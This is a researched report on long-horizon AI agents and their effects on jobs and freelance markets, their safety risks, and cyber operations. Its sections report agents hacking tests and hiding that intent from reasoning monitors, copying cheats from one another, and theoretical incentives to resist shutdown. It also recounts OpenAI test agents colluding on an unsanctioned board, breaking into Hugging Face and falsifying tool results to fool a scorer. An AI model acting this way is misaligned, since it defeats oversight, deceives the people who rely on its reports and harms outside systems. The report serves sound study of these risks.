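Here $r_{i,\tau}$ is the return on company $i$'s shares in week $\tau$, $r_{m,\tau}$ is the return on the whole stock market (both measured relative to a safe investment), and $F_\tau$ is that week's growth in agentic tokens. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the company's *agentic beta*, estimated over 26 weeks. If it is positive, then in weeks when agent use grows quickly, the company's shares tend to return more than the market's movement would predict.

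A company that investors expect agents to ruin would have a strongly negative beta and so count as having low exposure. High exposure is therefore closer to a sign that investors expect a company to gain from agents than a sign that agents threaten it. The researchers checked their measure and found that companies with higher betas later mentioned AI agents more often in their official filings and earnings calls.

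They matched the betas to 34.8 million US job postings from 1,784 listed companies. Companies with a beta one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine months, after adjusting for industry, size and other characteristics.

A second analysis uses the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, which made longer tasks easier to delegate. The researchers fixed each company's beta just before the release and compared postings afterwards. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with 4.7% lower growth in postings over six months. When they also adjusted for exposure to AI in general, the estimate was 4.2%, or about 82 fewer postings out of 2,006 for an average company.

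The decline was mostly in junior and mid-level work. In that adjusted comparison, non-senior postings grew 4.5% less, while senior postings showed no clear change. Postings that expected applicants to use AI tools also held steady, and advertised wages did not fall.

The researchers also measured exposure to AI in general, using total tokens, spending and daily users. This broad measure did not clearly predict postings once they accounted for agentic exposure, but it did predict about 9% higher growth in capital spending. Companies that gain from AI in general may be investing more, while those that gain from agents may be saving on staff. However, the two measures overlap heavily, with an average correlation of about 0.6. After the Claude Code release, their estimated effects on postings were 4.2% and 1.0%, with overlapping margins of error.

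Concluding that the release affected hiring requires assuming that high-beta and low-beta companies would have hired alike without it. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in any earlier month they tested, which supports this assumption. Even so, something else could have begun to affect the groups differently in autumn 2025.

The betas could be a source of error because each comes from only 26 weeks of volatile data, and the pre-release window began in the week of the April 2025 US tariff announcements. A company's beta might partly reflect how investors expected tariffs to affect it, and tariffs could also affect its hiring. Random noise in the betas would usually make the estimated effect too small, but a shared cause such as tariffs could create an apparent effect where none exists.

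The timing and the industries also fit poorly with agents being the cause. The estimated monthly effect was largest in January 2026, at 7.6%, and fell to 5.4% by June, although agentic tokens on OpenRouter grew 13-fold over the same period. The researchers found no clear effect in high technology and telecommunications, where coding agents should matter most, and the largest effect in health care.

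The study gives fairly good evidence that high-beta companies advertised fewer junior jobs, and weaker evidence that agents were the reason. A drop in postings also doesn't necessarily mean a drop in jobs, and a comparison between companies can't show whether total hiring fell or whether the companies produced more with the staff they had.

### Other evidence on jobs

Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026), in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, also used Lightcast postings and found little sign of a distinct AI-driven decline. They compared occupations, while Borri and colleagues compared companies and also found that standard measures of an occupation's exposure to AI did little to predict postings, so the two studies are compatible. A Federal Reserve note, *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, suggests that companies may be moving postings to other hiring priorities,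 which would hide losses in particular occupations.

Employment has fallen more clearly among young workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find that the chances of finding or switching jobs have also fallen more for workers with high exposure to AI.

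Rising interest rates may explain part of this. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work showing that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. These studies also mostly cover chatbots, since agentic tokens did not reach half of OpenRouter's total until March 2026.

### Freelance budgets and freelance pay

Freelance markets should react early, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can just stop posting jobs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported shifting demand and larger budgets for AI-related projects. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork sells access to freelancers, so both benefit from the message that AI creates more work for people.

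Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related freelance postings than for others in the same type of work and month, according to MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, while AI-related hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. These figures come from different sets of contracts, but together they suggest that the larger budgets mostly pay for more work. AI may not be the cause of these differences, because clients with big, complicated projects may be more likely to ask for it.

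Upwork (2026) is more positive, reporting that freelancers doing AI work earn 34% more per hour. That figure measures what freelancers earn, whereas the 1.5% measures what clients offer for similar work. Freelancers who do AI work may also be in fields that already paid better.

Small and simple freelance jobs are declining. Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Entry-level projects fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that a study of 49,610 Upwork freelancers by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang found that demand fell about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. In those categories, freelancers' qualifications and ratings became weaker predictors of who would get the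 work, and price became a stronger one.

None of this separates the effects of agents from those of chatbots. For example, a client who translates a leaflet with ChatGPT instead of hiring a translator on Upwork removes a job from the platform without using a long-running agent.

### Why is the effect on the whole economy hard to see?

The best-supported explanation is that agents perform poorly on complete tasks. Evaluators rejected about five in six of Fable 5's freelance projects, and Epoch would have sent back every output in its test. Hong and colleagues argue that economic impact lags because a person still has to find and fix each mistake, and they expect the impact to grow as agents reach the required standard on more tasks. These results are weaker evidence about software, where agents are strongest and automatic tests catch many errors.

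Adoption has also been slow, so statistics covering 2025 could hardly show much of agents' effect even if agents worked perfectly. Potts (2026) reports in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found AI use at work falls short of the industry's claims. In Borri and colleagues' sample, companies mentioned AI agents in only 5.5% of the six-month periods of filings examined, and using some form of AI in 26.9%. OpenRouter's figures show very fast growth, but from a tiny base and among users who had already chosen to pay for AI.

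A modest gain from agents would be easy to miss in national productivity figures. If agents took over tasks that account for 2% of all working hours and halved the time people spend on them, the economy would need 1% fewer hours for the same output. That would be worth a great deal of money, but an ordinary change in business conditions can move productivity by as much in a year. Even if the national figures did rise, that would not by itself show that agents were the cause.

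Bottlenecks reduce the gain further. If writing code takes a third of a software project's time, an agent that does it instantly shortens the project by at most a third, and by less if people then spend longer on review. The larger savings may come only after companies reorganise the work, as with the chains of AI steps that need only one check. Support for this explanation is mostly theoretical so far.

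Poor measurement probably hides some value in small jobs. When a client makes a poster with AI instead of paying a freelancer $200, recorded spending falls by nearly $200, although the client still has a poster. Official figures can therefore miss the benefit or record it as a loss. But poor measurement can't explain the projects that evaluators inspected and rejected.

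## Why does acting over a long period add risks that single answers lack?

A wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, so a person who reads it first can prevent the harm. An agent's actions take effect while it is still working, and the agent may take hundreds more actions before anyone looks at the result. Some harm comes from how steps combine, or from what the agent has read since it started. A reviewer who judges one output at a time can miss such harm even if every judgment is right.

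### Errors that take effect before anyone notices

Suppose the agent at the online shop misreads the refund rules and starts refunding customers who have already been refunded. Every refund is a plausible amount sent to a real customer. By the time somebody checks the accounts at the end of the day, a few hundred of these refunds may have gone out, and restoring the old code won't bring the money back.

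Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor error early in a run can cascade into actions with serious effects, and that people supervise agents only some of the time. They want evaluators to look at the process as well as the result, for instance by counting how often an agent breaks a constraint and checking that its record of actions is complete.

Longer runs are also more likely to include rare kinds of action. Irreversible actions made up an estimated 0.8% of Anthropic's sample. If they were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one, and a run of 500 would have a 98% chance. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many long runs may include none and a few may include dozens.

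Steps that are individually harmless can add up to harm. Suppose an agent preparing a sales report copies customers' addresses into a spreadsheet, saves the spreadsheet in the same folder as its charts, and later publishes the folder so managers can see the charts. The agent has permission and a good reason for each step, but the addresses are now online. A person approving the last command sees only a request to publish some charts. To catch the problem, they would need to know what went into the folder an hour earlier.

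### Goal drift and reward hacking

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually departs from its original instructions. Chen and colleagues call an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to make the shop's website faster without removing any features. The agent compresses the images, then simplifies the product pages, and finally drops the customer reviews because they have become the slowest part. Each change is small and makes the site faster, so it looks fine compared with the previous version. Someone would have to check the site against the original request to notice that the agent had broken it by removing a feature.

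An agent can lose that request altogether when its harness summarises a long history. If each summary has a 2% chance of leaving out a constraint, the constraint has about an even chance of surviving 34 summaries.

Reward hacking is different because the agent may stay focused on the measure of success. An agent giving a single answer can exploit only what it can guess about the marking, but over a long run it can investigate how the marking works, try several tricks, and perhaps interfere with the marking itself. Checking the final output is a poor defence because the agent has designed that output to pass.

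Monitoring an agent's reasoning helps, but it can backfire if developers also train the agent on the monitor's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's output part of the training reward, heavily trained agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to.

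### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid's own study tests whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Most of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

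Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid also put agents in teams of four or 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions from the previous round. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of these agents cheated. The difference came from one sentence, which told teams their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, four of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

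In later rounds, agents cheated 94% of the time if they found an accepted cheat in the record and 4% of the time if they found only honest work. In later experiments, Vaid wrote the record in advance, which made it possible to change one thing at a time.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
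| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This behavior may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Cheating can spread among agents even when a reviewer judges almost every output correctly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated anyway. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected work from the record would prevent this.

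Agents may copy a cheat because the "accepted" label looks like permission, or because the cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code always fails. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. The copying rate was still very high for a cheat recorded as penalised, which supports the second.

The effect can carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty. A bad example may therefore influence later work more within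 a long, unbroken conversation than through a written handover.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Three rounds after the first results came in, 30% of the other agents cheated when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%, although part of that gap could arise because all agents are more likely to cheat on some problems. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

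Warnings worked much better if they came before the record marked a cheat as accepted. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted.

These experiments are good evidence that agents influence one another, but they don't show what happens over days of work. Each agent could make at most 20 tool requests, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

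### Why planning further ahead makes resources useful

An agent can pose all of these risks without having a long-term plan. Some people also argue that planning further ahead would itself give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

Researchers describe how much an agent values the future with a *discount factor*, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after $n$ steps is worth $\gamma^n$ times as much as the same reward now. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 now or spend two steps preparing and then receive 3. The delayed reward is worth

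$$3\gamma^2 = \begin{cases} 0.75 & \text{if } \gamma = 0.5 \\ 2.43 & \text{if } \gamma = 0.9 \end{cases}$$

The agent with a discount factor of 0.5 takes the 1, while the agent with 0.9 prepares. The preference changes at about 0.58.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance at each preparatory step that somebody switches the agent off. For the more patient agent, the value of the delayed reward falls from 2.43 to 1.97. It still prefers to prepare, but it would gain up to 0.46 by removing the risk. The impatient agent collects its reward at once and loses nothing if somebody switches it off afterwards.

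The patient agent benefits from staying in operation because its plan takes time, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. Money, computing power and access to other systems could also be valuable to it, since they help with many different plans. The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims is called *instrumental convergence*.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. They define an agent's power in a state $s$ as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

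$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, which gives each state a reward, and $V_R^*$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$. $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

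If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there can choose the better one, which raises its power to 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

Switching an agent off usually leaves it in a single state, while staying on lets it reach many. Suppose an agent could end up in any of ten states, one of which is "off", and their rewards are all drawn in the same way. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, it will prefer "off" one time in ten. In Turner and colleagues' small example, an agent that looks only one step ahead is equally likely to choose the direction with few options or the one with many, so the preference for keeping options open depends on looking further ahead.

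The proof assumes a finite set of states, an agent that can observe all of them, and a policy that is exactly optimal. It also counts reward functions regardless of which ones developers would actually use. A developer could reward an agent for stopping on request, and then "off" would no longer be one of ten options ranked at random. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

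Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and resist their control. For example, an agent trained to maximise its reward has a reason to stop people from withholding that reward. They doubt that tests would reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, because an agent that expects developers to shut it down for misbehaving in a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

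This argument also assumes that the agent can plan well over a long period, values what happens after the test, and has a realistic opportunity to escape control. If one of these conditions is missing, the incentive is weak or the agent can't act on it. But developers may not be able to tell from good test results which conditions hold.

### Do real agents plan like this?

Turner himself later questioned how far a result about optimal policies applies to trained models. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli point out that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They extend the analysis to decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience. Dropping the assumption of optimality therefore doesn't refute the argument, but the strength of the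 tendency in any particular model remains an open question.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from a collection of bounded services, each with a specific task and limited resources, without needing a single agent with long-term goals. This would remove much of the incentive to resist shutdown, because a service has no goal left to pursue once its task is done. But dividing work among many services brings back the hand-offs and checks that firms want to avoid by giving one agent a long chain of steps. The services also have to stay separate, or together they may act like the long-running agent they were meant to replace.

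A third possibility is that long-running agents fail without pursuing any stable goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) distinguished an AI that narrowly pursues one wrong goal from one whose actions don't serve any consistent goal, and noted that humans, despite their intelligence, are often a "hot mess".

He and his co-authors later tested the idea on AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split their errors into two parts:

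$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much the results differ between runs. The researchers call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*.

Suppose two coding agents each fail three out of ten tests on average. The first fails the same three tests every time, so its error is all bias and its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is zero. The second has a 30% chance of failing each test. Its squared bias is 0.09 and its variance is 0.21, so its incoherence is 70%.

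The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Among runs of the same task, the longer ones were also less consistent in their errors, even though they scored about as well as the shorter ones, so the difficulty of longer tasks does not fully explain the pattern.

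As models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they stayed about as consistent or became less so. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance, as expected, but this rarely works for an agent acting in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The exception is training that rewards the wrong thing, where they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve.

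*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this technical meaning of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary one. In the comments below it, the paper's researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications. They had measured whether errors were consistent across separate runs, but had not studied whether an agent's errors within a single run all pointed the same way. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments also fit explanations unrelated to the models.

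An agent can behave inconsistently between runs but consistently within each one, and the difference matters for safety. For example, an agent might hide its failures in one run out of ten and work honestly in the other nine. If hiding a failure counts as an error of 1, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.09, so 90% of the error is "incoherent". Yet in that one run, the agent may deceive its user carefully for hours. A high incoherence score is therefore reassuring about whether many copies of an agent will all pursue the same wrong goal, but much less so about what one copy might do in a single long run.

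### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

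On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to work alone on one task. But the test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be solved in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

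OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

The agent that started the message board later passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The successor directed work across several projects involving hundreds of agents, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information. The group's work could therefore continue after individual agents stopped, and nobody could have understood it from one agent's final answer.

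Most of this effort was aimed at the test's scorer. Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers the test expected, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not found its answer in the intended way. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI did not have. An agent could have passed by simply submitting the answer, because a check of the output alone would not have detected the cheating.

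The investigators used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysis found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of other attempts, 66 were seeking shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 were trying to help other agents. Many had several goals. The main goal was to learn about the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

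The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them. One agent refused to join, according to an online discussion of the investigation.

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Even so, a reviewer who relies on an agent's record of its actions now has to consider whether the agent could have altered it.

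The inquiry had considerable limits. OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered, which excluded earlier message boards that agents had used during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, though METR says it marked any important removals. The investigators had data on a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, but this was far too much to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing. The investigators did not have time to carefully check how it classified motives.

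The remaining 95% or so of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype never intended for release. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often publicly available models would behave this way.

It is also hard to tell how strongly the agents influenced one another. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. This could reflect rapid contagion, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw a cheat, although the cheating was much simpler.

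### A wrong goal or accumulated confusion?

A harmful run may look the same whether the agent was pursuing a wrong goal or had lost track of what it was doing. Researchers can more easily tell which happened by changing the conditions and observing how the agent behaves.

| Test | Persistent wrong goal | Accumulated confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with a fresh agent | It goes wrong in the same direction | It goes wrong in different ways |
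| Block the agent's route | It finds another route to the same end | It stalls or does something unrelated |
| Correct a false belief | The aim survives, though the method may change | The harmful behaviour stops |
| Change what earns a reward | The behaviour changes to suit | The behaviour changes little |

No single test is decisive. For example, a badly worded instruction can cause every fresh agent to err in the same way, even if none of them has a harmful goal.

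The Hugging Face agents look fairly consistent on the first two tests. OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage, but by 8 July new agents had set up others. When one way of fooling the scorer failed, agents tried another. Telling the agents that nobody would read their transcripts would have been informative, but the investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

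Vaid tried such a correction by adding a note that the test was known to be faulty. The note cut copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Misunderstanding the test may therefore explain a good part of GPT-4.1's cheating, but not much of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

In the Hugging Face attack, too, many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and some confidently predicted system resets that never happened. They seem to have consistently aimed to pass the test, but with muddled ideas about how to do it.

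That aim fits only part of the argument about power. The agents sought access and infrastructure that could serve many purposes, as the argument predicts. But some of them gave up their own runs for the group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents protect their own continued operation. An agent that believed its task was already lost had little reason to keep running, so these cases don't show what an agent that still expected to succeed would do.

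According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them. The Hugging Face inquiry did not cover training, but one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why so many of them accepted assignments from agents they had never encountered.

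## How does long-horizon agency change cyber operations?

Breaking into a computer network is a long-horizon task, so agents that can finish long tasks can do more of an attack without human help. In the British government's latest tests, two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network in every run that finished. Real attackers, however, have mostly used agents to find well-known weaknesses faster and in more places.

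### Why an intrusion is a sequence

An intruder usually has to find a way in, work out what the network contains, gain wider access and then reach something valuable, such as a customer database. Nobody can plan the whole route from outside, because what the intruder can try next depends on what they discover inside the network.

An attacker using a chatbot that advises on one step at a time has to try each suggestion, interpret what happened and describe it well enough to get a useful next answer. This takes skill, and the attacker has to spend time on every victim. An agent receives the result directly and can still use it many steps later. One person can also run many agents at once.

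Agents that do single steps well can still fail at a complete attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once, but its average success rate on complete attack scenarios was 59%. The first figure overstates the model's reliability because a challenge counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 27% on complete scenarios, so the ability to connect the steps has improved quickly.

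### What the British tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to work through by itself. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates the theft of protected data from a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so an agent that doesn't finish still gets credit for its progress. The network is small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to it, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

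With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps on this range, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and an attacker could buy that improvement without knowing any more about hacking. AISI expects performance to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

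Later models began to finish whole ranges.

| Range | What it simulates | Defences | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small company | None | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A seven-step attack on an industrial control system | None | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Doing Life | An attack on a company network | Stronger controls, such as antivirus software | Kimi K3.1 Pro 3 of 10, Claude Mythos 5 2 of 10 |
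| Zero Energy | An attack on a hardened research company | Automated protection, but no security team | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Zero Energy is the hardest of these ranges. Its designers planted a route for the agent to find in The Last Ones but not in Zero Energy, so it has no set number of steps (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a fictional company's network with three separate parts. The agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

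GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs are too few to establish perfect reliability, since an agent that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed twelve times in a row about once in 20 tries. Even a 78% success rate would be far above the 60% that Mythos Preview achieved on a much easier network a few months earlier.

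The test's most important limit is that no person or AI watched for alerts or responded to them, although protective software ran on the machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result therefore doesn't show whether an agent could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. A setup mistake also gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same help.

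Other features of the test make the result harder to interpret. The network had no cloud services or real users, which gave the agents fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI did not try to find the best harness or the largest useful budget, and no person guided the agents, so a skilled attacker could probably achieve more with the same models.

The tests give a less complete picture of how long the work takes people. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes on a range that had taken five months to design, build and secure. These figures don't compare human and machine speed on the same task, because building a network is a different job from breaking into it.

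AISI has better human times for a separate set of narrower cyber tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. In February 2026, AISI calculated that the 80% time horizon on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then completed all six tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt, even with a tight limit on tokens. The set is now too easy to measure the best models' cyber time horizons.

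### From one espionage campaign to many attackers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected and stopped. The attackers manipulated Claude Code into targeting about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence" and estimated that 80–90% of the intrusion work was automated.

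People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic found that Claude's reports overstated what it had found and sometimes included login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

The automated share is a rough figure from the company that sells the model and holds the records, and it depends on what one counts. If an agent sends thousands of routine requests while a person makes five decisions, the agent takes nearly all of the actions but perhaps makes few of the choices that determine the outcome. The case is good evidence that attackers had delegated long stretches of work to an agent, but weaker evidence that they could have carried out the operation with a tenth of the expertise.

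In 2026, agents got into real systems without any attacker directing them. The largest case was the break-in at Hugging Face. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

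Deliberate use also spread. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the defence contractor Booz Allen, mentions a reported August operation by suspected Chinese actors against several government bodies in an Asian country. This is thin evidence, because the report gives few details and argues for faster American investment in AI attack and defence.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use ready-made harnesses that security professionals built to test their own defences, and run them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to closed ones. One of these harnesses was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups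 use it.

The NCSC's account differs greatly from the Zero Energy result. The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The agents were faster, more thorough and cheaper than people. This may change as stronger models become easier to obtain, but most attackers don't need an agent that can do original research as long as many organisations leave known weaknesses unfixed.

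It isn't clear how much total harm has increased. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that, as of 3 November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of weaknesses being discovered. The NCSC's warning three weeks later was about attacks that used AI. Both statements could be true if some attackers had switched to agents for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand.

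### Why attackers can use unreliable agents

Few companies would keep an agent that failed nine times out of ten, but an attacker might. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.9^{20} \approx 88\% \quad \text{for } p=0.1,\; n=20$$

Failures also harm attackers less than most users of agents. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official whose argument Martin summarises, points out that an attack usually has a clear sign of success and that a failed attack may not harm the attacker. Attackers can therefore check an agent's results easily. They lose only a minute if an agent falsely reports a working password, whereas errors in a set of accounts that an agent has reported as correct may cost a company a great deal.

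But repeated attempts on the same target are rarely independent. If one attempt fails because the organisation has fixed the weakness the agent relies on, the next 19 will probably fail too. The same average success rate of 10% can therefore lead to very different results over 20 attempts, depending on why attempts fail.

| Where the 10% comes from | 20 attempts on one target | One attempt on each of 20 targets |
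|---|---|---|
| Every attempt on every target has a 10% chance | 88% | 88% |
| Half of targets are secure, and attempts on the rest have a 20% chance | 49% | 88% |
| One target in ten always falls, and the rest never do | 10% | 88% |

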